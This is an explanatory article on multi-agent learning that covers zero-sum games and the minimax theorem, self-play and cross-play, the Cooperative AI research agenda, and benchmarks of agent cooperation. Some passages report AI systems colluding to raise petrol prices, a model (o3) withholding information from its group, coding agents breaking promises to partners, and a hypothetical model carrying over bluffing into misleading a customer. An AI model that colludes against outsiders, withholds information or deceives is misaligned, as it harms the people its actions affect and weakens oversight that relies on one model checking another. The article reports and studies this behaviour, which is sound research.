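# Cooperative and competitive multi-agent learning, and how well results from competitive games transfer

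## Zero-sum games, shared goals and four kinds of transfer

Multi-agent learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs learn while acting on one another. The best action for each program depends on what the others do, whether they are playing a game, sharing a road, bidding in an auction or working on a joint task. The field's best-known results come from two-sided contests, where programs that learned by playing against copies of themselves surpassed the best humans at chess, Go and two-player poker. In most other interactions, both sides can gain by cooperating, and researchers disagree about how much of the success in contests carries over to them. Part of the disagreement concerns a mathematical result that holds for two-sided contests and little else, and part arises because people use "transfer" to mean at least four different things.

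### Players, strategies and rewards

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) defines the simplest kind of game as a finite set of players, a finite set of actions for each player, and a reward function for each player that gives a number for every combination of actions. All players choose at the same time. A strategy, called a "policy" in machine learning, assigns a probability to each action, so "heads half the time" and "always heads" are both strategies. Chess also fits this definition if each action is a complete plan for every position that could arise, though nobody could write down such a plan.

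The relationship between the players' rewards matters most for learning. In a zero-sum game, the rewards always add up to zero, so one side gains only what others lose. In a common-interest game, all players receive the same reward. Mixed-motive games cover the wide range between these two, where the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The Stag Hunt is a standard example: two hunters get 4 each if both go for the stag and 2 each if both go for hares, but if only one goes for the stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 3.

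Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, treat these as regions of one range, with pure conflict at one edge and pure common interest at the other. The edge of pure conflict is thin. If two players have two actions each and one records only how each player ranks the four outcomes, there are 144 distinct games, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. (That is a count of possible games. How often people or programs meet each of them is a separate matter.)

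### Learning by playing oneself

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It acts according to its current strategy, receives a reward, and adjusts the strategy so that actions that led to more reward than usual become more likely. It repeats this thousands or millions of times. In self-play, the program's opponents or teammates are copies of itself.

*GameSmith* (2026) trains a language model on two-player games by having it play both seats, with a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Each update calculates an adjustment for each seat, treating the opponent's moves as a fixed part of the environment, and then sums the two adjustments. The seats must be handled separately because their rewards in a zero-sum game always average to zero, whatever the model does, so the average can't be used to improve the model.

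Self-play is attractive because it gives the learner an opponent of about its own strength at every stage, from beginner to master, without a human teacher. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a known defect, which is that self-play can go in cycles. The program learns to beat its latest strategy, then learns to beat the new one, and in the process loses the ability to beat versions it had already beaten. Rock-paper-scissors is a pure example of this kind of cycle. Training against a mixture of all earlier versions breaks the cycle but uses many games on opponents too weak to learn from. A refinement picks past opponents according to how often the current version beats them.

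### Von Neumann's theorem

Take a zero-sum game with two players, A and B. Let A use strategy x and B use strategy y, and write u(x, y) for A's average reward. B's average reward is then −u(x, y). The minimax theorem, which von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele*, proved for games with finitely many actions, is the equation

max over x of [min over y of u(x, y)] = min over y of [max over x of u(x, y)].

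On the left, A announces a strategy first and B replies with whatever hurts A most, so A picks the strategy with the best worst case. On the right, B announces first. Announcing first is usually a disadvantage for a player who must name a single action, but by the theorem the disadvantage disappears when players can announce probabilities over actions instead. Both sides equal the value of the game, and a strategy that secures this value is a minimax strategy.

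A player with a minimax strategy therefore gets, on average, at least the value of the game against every opponent, even one who knows the strategy in advance. If the game favours neither side, its value is zero, so the player does not lose on average to anyone. However, the strategy does not guarantee winning as much as possible. For example, someone who plays rock, paper and scissors at random only breaks even against an opponent who always plays rock.

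The other property is less obvious and matters more here. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. A game can have many of these. Suppose a two-player zero-sum game has two, (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), and suppose A comes to the table with x₁ while B comes with y₂. Then

u(x₁, y₁) ≥ u(x₂, y₁) ≥ u(x₂, y₂) ≥ u(x₁, y₂) ≥ u(x₁, y₁).

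The first step holds because A cannot gain by leaving the equilibrium (x₁, y₁), and the second because B cannot gain by leaving (x₂, y₂). The third and fourth repeat the argument with the equilibria exchanged. Since the chain ends where it began, all its terms are equal. The mismatched pair (x₁, y₂) therefore has the same payoff as the matched pairs, and it is also an equilibrium. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) calls this property interchangeability and makes it the condition for calling a game "solvable". Every two-person zero-sum game meets this condition.

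Self-play succeeds in zero-sum games because it doesn't matter which equilibrium a player has learned. Some accounts get this reason slightly wrong. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025), for instance, attributes the success to zero-sum games having only a single mixed equilibrium, but many have several.

### Matching pennies

Two players, A and B, each show heads or tails. A wins 1 from B if the coins match, and B wins 1 from A if they differ. If A shows heads with probability p and B with probability q, A's average reward is (2p − 1)(2q − 1). When p is 1/2, the first factor is zero, so B's choice has no effect on the average reward. The same is true for A's choice when q is 1/2, and the only equilibrium is for both to show heads half the time.

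Now train two pairs of players separately and seat A from one run opposite B from the other. If both runs reached the equilibrium, the strangers average 0, just as each pair did at home. Small errors do little harm. With p at 0.52 and q at 0.47 the average is 0.04 × (−0.06), or about a quarter of one per cent of the stake. An opponent trained specifically against the player who shows heads 52 per cent of the time could do better, but only by showing tails every time, and would gain 0.04 a round. (The gain available to such an opponent is the strategy's exploitability.)

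Reaching the equilibrium takes some care even in a game this small. Albrecht and colleagues warn that two players who keep adapting to each other can cycle through strategies without settling. They also show a learning method that leads two rock-paper-scissors players, after many rounds, to choose all three actions equally often.

An early success of self-play was TD-Gammon, a backgammon program of the 1990s that reached champion level. AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned Go without human games, and AlphaZero (2018) extended the approach to chess and the Japanese game shogi. AlphaZero uses one neural network for both sides, rotating the board 180 degrees and swapping the colours when the other player is to move. The network estimates how good positions are, a tree search uses the estimates to choose moves, and the resulting games supply training data for the network. *Learning to Play* (2026) stresses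 that this loop was delicate because the network and the search each learn from the other's output, and that keeping it stable took small steps, deliberate exploration and a very large number of games.

Poker players hide their cards and have to randomise, so search of the kind AlphaZero uses is not enough. Researchers made progress by minimising regret, which is how much better a player would have done by always playing the single action that was best in hindsight. By 2017 programs were beating leading professionals at two-player poker.

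None of these programs computed an exact equilibrium of chess or Go, so the theorem does not strictly cover them. It still describes what they approach, because more computation brings a program closer to a strategy that is safe against any opponent. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that self-play can in principle solve any finite two-player zero-sum game, given enough computing power and memory.

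### Two buttons

In a variant of matching pennies, B also wants a match. Each player presses a left or right button, and both receive 1 if they press the same one and 0 otherwise.

| The two choices are | Matching pennies: A, B | Two buttons: A, B |
|---|---|---|
| the same | +1, −1 | 1, 1 |
| different | −1, +1 | 0, 0 |

Apart from the scale, only B's rewards differ between the two games. The new game has three equilibria: both press left, both press right, or both choose at random. The reward is 1 in the first two and averages 1/2 in the third.

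Self-play easily finds one of the good equilibria. If the program happens to start by pressing left 52 per cent of the time, the average reward is 0.52 for left and 0.48 for right, so training makes left slightly more likely. That raises the reward for left further, and soon the program always presses left. It then scores 1 with its copy, the maximum. Another run with a different random start may settle on right and also score 1.

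When a player from one run is paired with a player from another, four cases are equally likely: left-left, left-right, right-left and right-right. These score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The average is 1/2, although each pair either always succeeds or always fails.

"Press left" is a convention, one of several equally workable ways to coordinate, and it succeeds only if the other agents use it too. Cross-play exposes such conventions by pairing agents from separate training runs, and it has become the usual test in this area, as *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes. Self-play scores cannot reveal the problem because a program playing with itself always shares its partner's conventions.

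In the two-button game, more training does not improve a program's average score with partners from other runs. Let p be the probability that a run presses left after a given amount of training. Nothing in the game distinguishes the buttons, so an unbiased training procedure favors left as often as right, and p averages 1/2 across runs. Two independent runs with probabilities p₁ and p₂ match with probability p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), which averages 1/4 + 1/4, or 1/2, however long training lasts. The self-play score, p² + (1 − p)², rises from 1/2 to 1 during training. Untrained programs therefore do as well with strangers as with their copies, and training creates a gap by improving only their play with copies.

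Bakhtin and colleagues make the same argument about games in which a program has to cooperate with people, where self-play doesn't guarantee good results even with infinite computing power. Their clearest example is a program that learns to communicate by talking only to itself. It would almost certainly not end up speaking English, so an English speaker would find it a poor partner, however well it worked with copies of itself.

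The gap closes when both sides share something before they meet, such as a traffic law or a record of how the partner usually plays. If a common bias made each run end on left nine times in ten, strangers would match 82 per cent of the time (0.81 + 0.01). Sometimes the game itself contains enough of a hint. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) used ten levers instead of two buttons. When a match on any lever scores 1, strangers can only guess, and they average 0.1. Hu and colleagues then lowered the reward for one lever to 0.9. A program trained by ordinary self-play chose one of the levers worth 1, scored 1 with itself, and failed completely with partners from other runs. The paper's method, other-play, trains a program with a partner for whom the indistinguishable levers have been shuffled, so that no private agreement about them can form. A program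 trained this way chose the 0.9 lever every time and scored 0.9 both with itself and with strangers.

Other-play does solve the lever game, but only because one lever differs from the rest. In the two-button game neither button stands out, and other-play still scores only 1/2. Agreeing in advance on "left" helps only if both designers mean the same button by "left". *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) builds its version of the problem around this difficulty, and the task is to decide which learning algorithm to recommend to players who share no labels for their actions.

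How much players lose from a mismatch depends on the game. Nash's paper includes a harsher version of the two-button game, in which both players get 1 for a match and −10 for a mismatch. Nash listed it as unsolvable because its equilibria are not interchangeable. Two players who each settled on an action at random in separate runs would average −4.5.

Self-play can also fail when programs play only with the partners they trained with. In a two-player zero-sum game, each player gets the same payoff in every equilibrium, but in the Stag Hunt one equilibrium gives each player 4 and another gives each player 2. Early in training, when the partner still acts nearly at random, hunting the stag yields 2 on average and hunting hares yields 2.5. Albrecht and colleagues explain that programs that learn independently therefore tend to drift towards hunting hares. Once both do so, neither gains by switching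 alone. A partner with the same bad habit doesn't push a program to change it, as an opponent looking for weaknesses would in a competitive game.

### Why two sides and not three

The number of players matters even in zero-sum games, as a three-player version of the button game shows. Each player presses left or right. If one player presses a different button from the other two, that player gets a reward of -2 and the others get 1 each. If all three press the same button, everyone gets 0, so the rewards always add up to zero.

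Everyone pressing left is an equilibrium, since anyone who switched alone would lose 2, and so is everyone pressing right. If a player from a run that learned "left" joins two from a run that learned "right", it loses 2 every round, so equilibrium strategies are no longer interchangeable. They are no longer safe either. Pressing at random is also an equilibrium strategy, worth 0 if the other two press at random as well, but it loses an average of 1 a round if those two always press the same button as each other. Two of the players have a common interest at the expense of the third, which creates a coordination problem even though the game is zero-sum.

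Dafoe and colleagues argue that pure conflict is almost confined to two players because a third player will typically give some pair a chance to cooperate, if only against whoever is left. They allow one exception, which is that a game with more players can amount to a series of separate two-player contests if no player can intervene in the others' contests.

The guarantee depends on the number of sides, though, and a side may have several members. The video game Dota 2 sets two teams of five against each other, and Bakhtin and colleagues treat it as equivalent to a two-player game because teammates share all their information. Without that sharing, the members of each team would face a common-interest game among themselves. Self-play has also produced strong programs for six-player poker, which the theorem does not cover. Bakhtin and colleagues attribute this to how adversarial the game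 is. Self-play can therefore work without the guarantee, but each case needs its own evidence. Some of the most direct evidence comes from the board game Diplomacy, which can be played with two sides or seven.

### Four things that might transfer

When someone claims that results from competitive games do or do not carry over, the claim may concern any of the following.

- Transfer of method is a training method or guarantee from one kind of game holding in another. Regret minimisation is an example: researchers developed a version of it for poker and later, as Dafoe and colleagues report, used it to improve results in mixed-motive games.
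- Transfer to new partners is an agent performing well with people or agents it was not trained with. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, it often fails: *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (2026) recalls that programs which score well together do badly with partners from separate training.
- Transfer of skill is training on a game improving performance on other games or on tasks that are not games. A language model that played zero-sum games against itself and afterwards solved more mathematics problems would be an example.
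- Transfer of behaviour is habits learned under competition appearing in how a model acts. A model that learned to bluff at cards and then misled a customer would be an example.

Each kind of transfer needs different evidence, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the others. In the two-button game, self-play transfers as a method because it still finds an equilibrium and the best possible score, but transfer to new partners fails half the time. A test on mathematics problems could show a large transfer of skill without measuring whether the model had become more willing to deceive. Transfer of behaviour also differs from the other kinds because people may well hope not to find it.

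## The proposal to put cooperation first in multi-agent research

If little carries over from zero-sum games, researchers could study cooperation directly instead of waiting for it to emerge from work on competition. Dafoe and colleagues made the best-known case for this in 2020, when most of them worked at DeepMind, the company that built AlphaZero. A short follow-up appeared in *Nature* in 2021. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds such research, also came after the 2020 paper. The first grant on its list is $500,000 for a new laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2024).

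Dafoe and colleagues define a problem of cooperation as a situation in which agents could improve their joint welfare but cannot easily do so. Their examples range from a car that needs to cross several busy lanes to governments preparing for a pandemic. They take the agents' goals as given, which separates the subject from alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its owner intends. Two AI assistants could each do exactly what their owners intend and still fail to reach a deal that both owners want.

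### Joint gains, and who pays for them

The central argument is that most interactions outside games involve some common interest, but a program trained only on zero-sum games never earns a reward for finding a joint gain, because those games contain none. Such a program could therefore be unbeatable at chess, Go and poker without ever having practised finding joint gains, which most interactions call for.

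The premise about zero-sum games is true by definition, but the one about the rest of the world has less support. Pure conflict is a small part of the space of possible games, and Dafoe and colleagues say only that they believe it is rare in the real world too. They add that even close rivals usually acquire a common interest once one of them can pay the other. Suppose a painting is worth 100 to one bidder and 60 to another. If they bid against each other, the price climbs to about 60, so the first bidder gains about 40 and the second gains nothing. If the first instead pays the second 20 not to bid and then buys the painting for almost nothing, the first gains about 80 and the second gains 20.

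The extra 60 comes from the seller. A joint gain is a gain for a particular group, and a program that is good at finding joint gains will also find those that come at the expense of someone outside the group. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) call unwanted cooperation between AI systems collusion. One of their cases is the German petrol market, where stations began in 2017 to adopt software that sets prices in response to competitors and other data. Margins rose by 28 per cent in markets with two sellers. They also point out that several methods for keeping AI systems safe, such as having one model look for faults in another, depend on the systems not cooperating.

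Dafoe and colleagues accept that groups can use cooperative skill to exclude outsiders, and want the field to study this. This possibility makes "more cooperation" a poor training target on its own, because somebody also has to decide whose welfare counts.

### Why the field studied contests

Another argument is that cooperative settings have been neglected. If researchers have put most of their effort into zero-sum games, and the results do not extend to other games, then cooperative settings should offer more unexplored ground. To test the first premise, Dafoe and colleagues sorted multi-agent papers using keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma" and counted which kind other papers cited. In machine learning and reinforcement learning papers, around 10–15 per cent of citations to multi-agent work were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2 per cent in economics papers and 4 per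 cent in other multi-agent papers.

Keywords are a rough guide, and a share of citations cannot show that another paper on cooperation would be worth more than one on poker. The field was also already turning towards common-interest games such as Hanabi and Overcooked, a cooking game for two, as Dafoe and colleagues themselves noted.

The other premise, that the results do not extend, has firmer support. A minimax strategy is safe against every opponent, so the designer of a two-player poker program can ignore who the opponent will be. Hammond and colleagues show how cooperative systems can fail when their designers do the same. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on American driving rules, which have drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian conventions, which have them pull over to the left. Together, the two models failed to clear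 a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Because the experimenters trained the models to disagree, the result shows how severe such a failure can be, but not how often it would arise.

Researchers had good reasons for choosing competitive games. A win is easy to count, and in self-play the opponent improves along with the learner, so the task never becomes too easy. Dafoe and colleagues say zero-sum games were productive for early research because they are so tractable. They add that a replacement would need tasks in which cooperative ability is crucial to success and can be learned and measured.

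Common-interest games are almost as easy to score as zero-sum games. The shared reward is a clear score, although it may mean little with a different partner, and a partner with bad habits does nothing to correct the learner's. Mixed-motive games are harder to score because two players can disagree about which of several results is good. The defenders of competition seem to be right about this difficulty. Zero-sum games come with a measure of success, but anyone training programs on mixed-motive games has to define one.

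### Understanding, communication, commitment and institutions

Dafoe and colleagues name four things that cooperation requires. The first is understanding what others want, believe and can do. They illustrate it with a game in which two players, A and B, each cooperate or defect. Payoffs are written with A's reward first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 1, 1 | −0.1, 0 |
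| A defects | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0 |

B does better by cooperating whatever A does. If A knows this, A cooperates too and both get 1. But if A knows nothing about B's rewards and treats B's two actions as equally likely, A expects 0.45 from cooperating and 0.5 from defecting. A therefore defects, B cooperates, and they end with 0 and 0.5. Both would have preferred the outcome worth 1 to each, and they missed it only because A didn't know B's rewards.

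Communication can supply such facts if the agents share a language and have reason to believe each other. A self-driving car that idles in a narrow car park may need to tell the cars behind it that it is waiting for a space. Commitment matters when an agent would be tempted to break a promise. A driver may be willing to let another car in only if that car will keep moving across the lanes instead of staying in front. Institutions are the norms, laws and other structures that make cooperation easier for a whole population, such as congestion charges or reputation systems.

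All of these capabilities can also be used to deceive or coerce. An agent that can model what others believe can more easily mislead them, and one that can commit to a promise can also commit to a threat. Dafoe and colleagues concede that some cooperative capabilities are closely related to coercive ones and that learning may not cleanly separate them. The Cooperative AI Foundation has since funded Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, to develop measures of coercive capability in AI systems, because making commitments credible can help agents both cooperate and coerce. Institutions may be a partial exception. Contract law, for instance, enforces promises but not those extracted by threats. That would be a reason to work on the rules around agents before making agents more persuasive or better at committing themselves.

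### Several fair outcomes

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works to prevent suffering on a vast scale from advanced AI, supports the proposal but wants to shift its emphasis. The group argues that multi-agent learning has concentrated on pure competition and pure cooperation, while most real interactions are mixed-motive. Dafoe and colleagues also ask for work on mixed motives. The group also considers the usual mixed-motive tests too easy.

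In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Cooperation may be hard for programs to reach there, but only one outcome counts as cooperative. In a game called Bach or Stravinsky, two friends want to spend the evening together, but one prefers a Bach concert and the other prefers Stravinsky. Suppose a shared evening is worth 3 to the friend who gets the preferred composer and 2 to the other, and an evening apart is worth 0 to both. Both concerts are reasonable cooperative outcomes. If two separately trained programs have each settled on one composer at random, they choose different concerts half the time and average 1.25 each, instead of the 2.5 they would average if they always chose the same one.

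This is the two-button game again, except that the designers are no longer indifferent between the conventions. In the button game they would happily agree on "left", but here each designer would like the other to give way.

The Center on Long-Term Risk reports an experiment with LOLA, a learning method in which each program takes account of how its behaviour will change what the other learns. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, programs from separate training runs cooperated about as well as programs from the same run. In repeated Bach or Stravinsky, programs from separate runs often ended with results worse for both than some available alternative. As a partial remedy, the group trains each program to play by several standards of fairness and has the programs settle on one before they play. The games are very small, and LOLA is one of several methods the group tested, but the result suggests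 that success in the Prisoner's Dilemma, on which much of the literature relies, is weak evidence of how well programs will bargain.

### Failures between systems that work

The remaining argument for putting cooperation first is about safety. People and companies will deploy many AI agents that deal with one another, but developers mostly test those agents in isolation. Making each agent safe by itself would not be enough, because some failures appear only when agents interact, even if each one does what its owner wants.

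Hammond and colleagues sort these failures by what the agents want and what people want from them:

- Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents that share a goal, as in the driving experiment.
- Conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents with different goals, and it covers any mixed-motive outcome that is not Pareto-optimal, meaning that someone could have done better at nobody's expense. It includes wars, but also assistants that reserve a table at every restaurant in town so that their owners can choose later.
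- Collusion is cooperation in a setting where people wanted competition, such as a market.

As an example of conflict, they cite an experiment in which language models shared a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. The experiment tested 15 models, all from 2024 or earlier, and even the most advanced kept the resource from collapsing only 54 per cent of the time.

They expect the three failures to develop differently. Miscoordination should become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about others. When agents want the same thing and can talk, one can announce a plan and the rest can follow it, since none has a reason to lie. Conflict and collusion may get worse as agents become more capable, because the agents' own goals work against the result people want.

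### Whether capability brings cooperation

The most serious objection to the proposal is that cooperation is beneficial, so a sufficiently capable system should work out how to do it, and special research would be wasted or at least premature. The Center on Long-Term Risk agrees that very intelligent agents will often find ways to cooperate, but it lists causes of conflict that intelligence does not remove. Each side may have private information and a reason to misrepresent it, or may be unable to make a promise that the other can rely on. Early systems may also have to bargain over the design of their successors, and could lock in bad habits before wiser agents exist. Dafoe and colleagues make the related point that protocols and norms tend to outlast the circumstances that produced them.

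Most of the experimental evidence concerns the easier case, where agents have no conflict of interest. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026), ten copies of a language model played 20 rounds in which each had tasks that required information held by the others. Agents could share information without penalty, a public directory listed who held what, and all agents were instructed to maximise the group's total revenue. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79 per cent as many tasks as a simple program that always asked, shared and submitted. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 50 per cent, and o3, the stronger model, only 17 per cent. Across eight models, the correlation between this score and a general capability rating was 0.16, but that is too few models to rule out even a fairly strong relationship.

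To find out why models failed, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. The score for o3 rose to 95 per cent when software answered every request, so the model could evidently ask for pieces and finish tasks. Its score stayed at 15 per cent when it only had to answer requests from software. The researchers conclude that o3 withheld information.

The same interpretation fits o3-mini less well. It had answered about 95 per cent of requests in the ordinary runs, yet its score dropped from 50 to 17 per cent once software made the requests. Unwillingness to share would not produce such a drop, and the flood of automatic requests may have disrupted its play. The remedies were also simple. Spelling out the steps roughly doubled the performance of models that had struggled to carry them out, and a small bonus for sharing helped those that had withheld information. A failure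 that a few sentences or a bonus can repair is real, but it hardly calls for a new research field.

Programming tasks offer more realistic tests of cooperation and can be scored as clearly as competitive games. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 tasks written by programmers and based on real open-source software. In each task, two agents are each assigned a different feature to build. The features are compatible but usually require changes to overlapping code. Each agent sees only its own assignment and works on its own copy of the code, but the two can exchange messages at any time. They succeed if the merged code passes the tests for both features. Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25 per cent of the time, about half the rate of a single agent that built both features.

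Splitting a job makes it harder for anyone, so a gap between solo and joint performance is by itself weak evidence that agents cooperate poorly. The version that Khatua and colleagues presented in October 2026 therefore includes a human comparison. Under the same constraints, pairs of developers solved 9 in 10 tasks, while agents solved about 3 in 10. Even when each agent could complete its own feature alone, the best models failed roughly half the time when working together.

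The agents could easily have announced a plan and followed it at any point. They used up to a fifth of their steps to send messages, which reduced clashes between their edits but did not significantly raise the success rate. They would agree on who should change which lines but never discuss what the code in those lines had to do. Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failures by hand. In 42 per cent, an agent ignored work its partner had clearly announced, and in another 32 per cent, an agent did not do what it had promised. The remaining 26 per cent were breakdowns in communication, such as an unanswered question.

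Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues ran a similar test with newer models in November 2026 (*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*). The agents work for different developers and may not know of each other. In some tasks, the two developers' requests conflict over the same code, although one solution can satisfy both. In others, the two pieces of work have to fit together. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both developers.

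| Arrangement | Requests that collide | Work that must fit together |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62 | 86 |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54 | 77 |
| Two at once, unaware of each other | 16 | 57 |
| Two at once, each told that the other exists | 26 | 60 |
| Two at once, with the best message system | 32 | 77 |
| Two at once, with messages and the partner's request | 56 | 83 |

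Three open-weight models showed the same large drop. On requests that collide, their average success rate fell from 60 per cent with one agent to 19 per cent with two agents that were unaware of each other.

In the last row, each Claude agent could read the other's request and was told to solve both problems. This closed most of the gap, at nearly three times the cost of a single agent on the requests that collide, so the agents could evidently build a joint solution. When they had only a message channel, they often discussed the right subjects but read messages too late or not at all, or agreed on a design and then failed to carry it out. Taking turns also recovered most of the loss, at little extra cost. Turn-taking is an institution in the sense of Dafoe and colleagues and required no improvement in the agents, but it would not suit a company with a thousand programmers, since every agent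 would have to wait for all the others.

None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026, and the two programming tests differ too much to reveal a trend. The tests do show that agents able to do a job alone can fail at it together, even when they communicate fluently. Hammond and colleagues may still be right that miscoordination will fade, but better communication alone has not been enough.

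There is much less evidence on mixed motives. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest at a 2024 machine learning conference, with 197 participants and 25 teams that submitted agents. The agents acted in five kinds of text scenario: haggling over fruit, choosing a pub with friends, deciding whether to join a strike, negotiating an alliance between villages, and playing small games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma on a reality show. In the final evaluation, the agents faced new versions of these scenarios with unfamiliar characters, and were sometimes in the majority and sometimes the newcomer.

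The average agent scored 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible result) to 1 (the highest). Only five agents did significantly better than the organisers' baseline. Scores fell by ten to twenty percentage points in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour.

The contest cannot show whether capability helps, because every team had to use the same small model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and could write only the code around it. Several participants told Smith and colleagues that their agents had done much better on the practice scenarios, so some of the shortfall may come from tuning the agents to those scenarios. Scoring was also difficult, because the organisers had to decide in advance which strategies counted as cooperative.

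### What the foundation pays for

A company that runs a team of agents loses money when they get in each other's way, so it has a strong incentive to fix the problem. Nobody has the same incentive to fix problems between agents with different owners. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*, from June 2026, makes a similar distinction. It offers grants of up to $1 million for work on large populations of agents that many actors deploy, and leaves aside problems that market forces will address.

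The 2026 call has four priorities: realistic test environments, the science of agent networks, infrastructure for identity, reputation and commitment, and methods of oversight and control. An earlier call, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025*, accepted only research, not educational or advocacy projects. The foundation also published the report by Hammond and colleagues and helped sponsor the Concordia contest, so a fair part of the case for the proposal comes from people who already favoured it. Their priorities have changed, though. Dafoe and colleagues wanted agents with better cooperative skills, and none of the four priorities is mainly about training such agents.

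## How hard each kind of game is to solve, and what that implies for language models

Every two-player zero-sum game has a minimax strategy, but finding it can be hard. Complexity theory measures how the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size. Games range from trivial to intractable by this measure, with two-player zero-sum games near the easy end and some cooperative problems near the hard end. Much of the difficulty comes from players who hold different information or cannot coordinate their random choices. This happens in competitive games too, so the results don't by themselves show that cooperation is harder.

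### What "hard" means

In complexity theory, a problem is a whole family of cases, such as finding a Nash equilibrium of any two-player game. The size of a case is the length of its description, which for a table of rewards is roughly the number of entries. Theorists study how the number of steps needed to solve the hardest cases grows with their size. If it grows no faster than some fixed power of the size, the problem is in the class P and counts as tractable. For example, if the number of steps grows with the square of the size, doubling the size of the table quadruples the number of steps. But if the number of steps doubles with every added entry, a table with a few hundred entries is already too large to solve in practice.

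Four larger classes matter for games, and Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, give a short introduction to them:

- NP contains yes-or-no questions for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. An example is whether a social network contains a given number of people who all know one another. Checking a list of names is quick, but nobody has a fast way to find the names.
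- PSPACE contains problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. (It also appears in a theorem about debate between AI systems.)
- EXP contains problems that a program can solve in exponential time.
- NEXP resembles NP, except that the proposed solution may be exponentially long and checking it may take exponential time.

Each class contains the ones listed before it, and all of them contain P. A problem is hard for a class if a program can efficiently translate every problem in the class into it, so that a fast method for it would solve them all. A hard problem that also belongs to the class is called complete.

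Mathematicians have proved that P is smaller than EXP and NEXP, but not that it is smaller than NP or PSPACE, so many hardness results are conditional. This is still true after a year in which AI systems settled many open problems in the field. The complexity theorist Fortnow (2026) pointed out in *Open No More* that none of the 722 mathematical manuscripts OpenAI released in October 2026 brought P versus NP closer to an answer.

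### A zero-sum game as a linear program

Take matching pennies with uneven stakes. A wins 2 from B if both show heads and 1 if both show tails, and loses 1 if the coins differ. If A shows heads with probability x, A's average reward is 2x − (1 − x) = 3x − 1 when B shows heads, and −x + (1 − x) = 1 − 2x when B shows tails. A wants the largest amount v that is secure against both replies:

maximise v
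subject to v ≤ 3x − 1, v ≤ 1 − 2x and 0 ≤ x ≤ 1.

The first limit rises with x and the second falls, so the best choice is where they cross, at x = 2/5 and v = 1/5. A should show heads two times in five, and will then average 0.2 a round whatever B does. Heads can win A more, but A shows it less than half the time because B has a reason to avoid it.

This is a linear program, which means finding the largest value of a linear expression within linear limits. If A has n actions, the program has n + 1 unknowns and one limit for each of B's actions, so it is about as large as the reward table. Computers can solve linear programs in polynomial time, so two-player zero-sum games are in P. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) surveys this and similar results at length.

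### Any equilibrium, and the best one

The linear program works because B's best reply is also the worst one for A, so A can plan for the worst case without considering what B wants. In other two-player games, A has to predict B's choice from B's own rewards, and B's best choice depends on A's. Given the set of actions each player uses in an equilibrium, linear programming can find the probabilities. But a player with 50 actions has about 10¹⁵ possible sets, and the running time of every known method grows exponentially in the worst case.

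The problem of finding a Nash equilibrium belongs to PPAD, a class of search problems whose solutions exist for the same combinatorial reason as Nash equilibria. NP-completeness doesn't fit because, as *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) explains, NP contains yes-or-no questions, and the answer to "does this game have a Nash equilibrium?" is always yes. A PPAD problem is like searching an enormous building in which every room has at most one entrance and one exit, all of them one-way. You start in a room with an exit but no entrance. Since you can never enter a room twice, your route must eventually stop, so the building has at least one other room with a single door. The task is to find such a room. You can always find one by following the exits, but this may take exponentially many steps.

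Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete for games with four or more players, and others soon extended this to three, as *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007) recounts. Chen and Deng then proved it for two players. Approximate equilibria are not much easier to find. According to *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), the two-player problem remains PPAD-complete even if players may still gain a little by switching strategies, as long as the permitted gain shrinks as a power of the payoff table's size. If the permitted gain is fixed, a known algorithm takes time that grows faster than any power of the table's size but much more slowly than an exponential. Rubinstein showed that, under a plausible assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm exists for this case.

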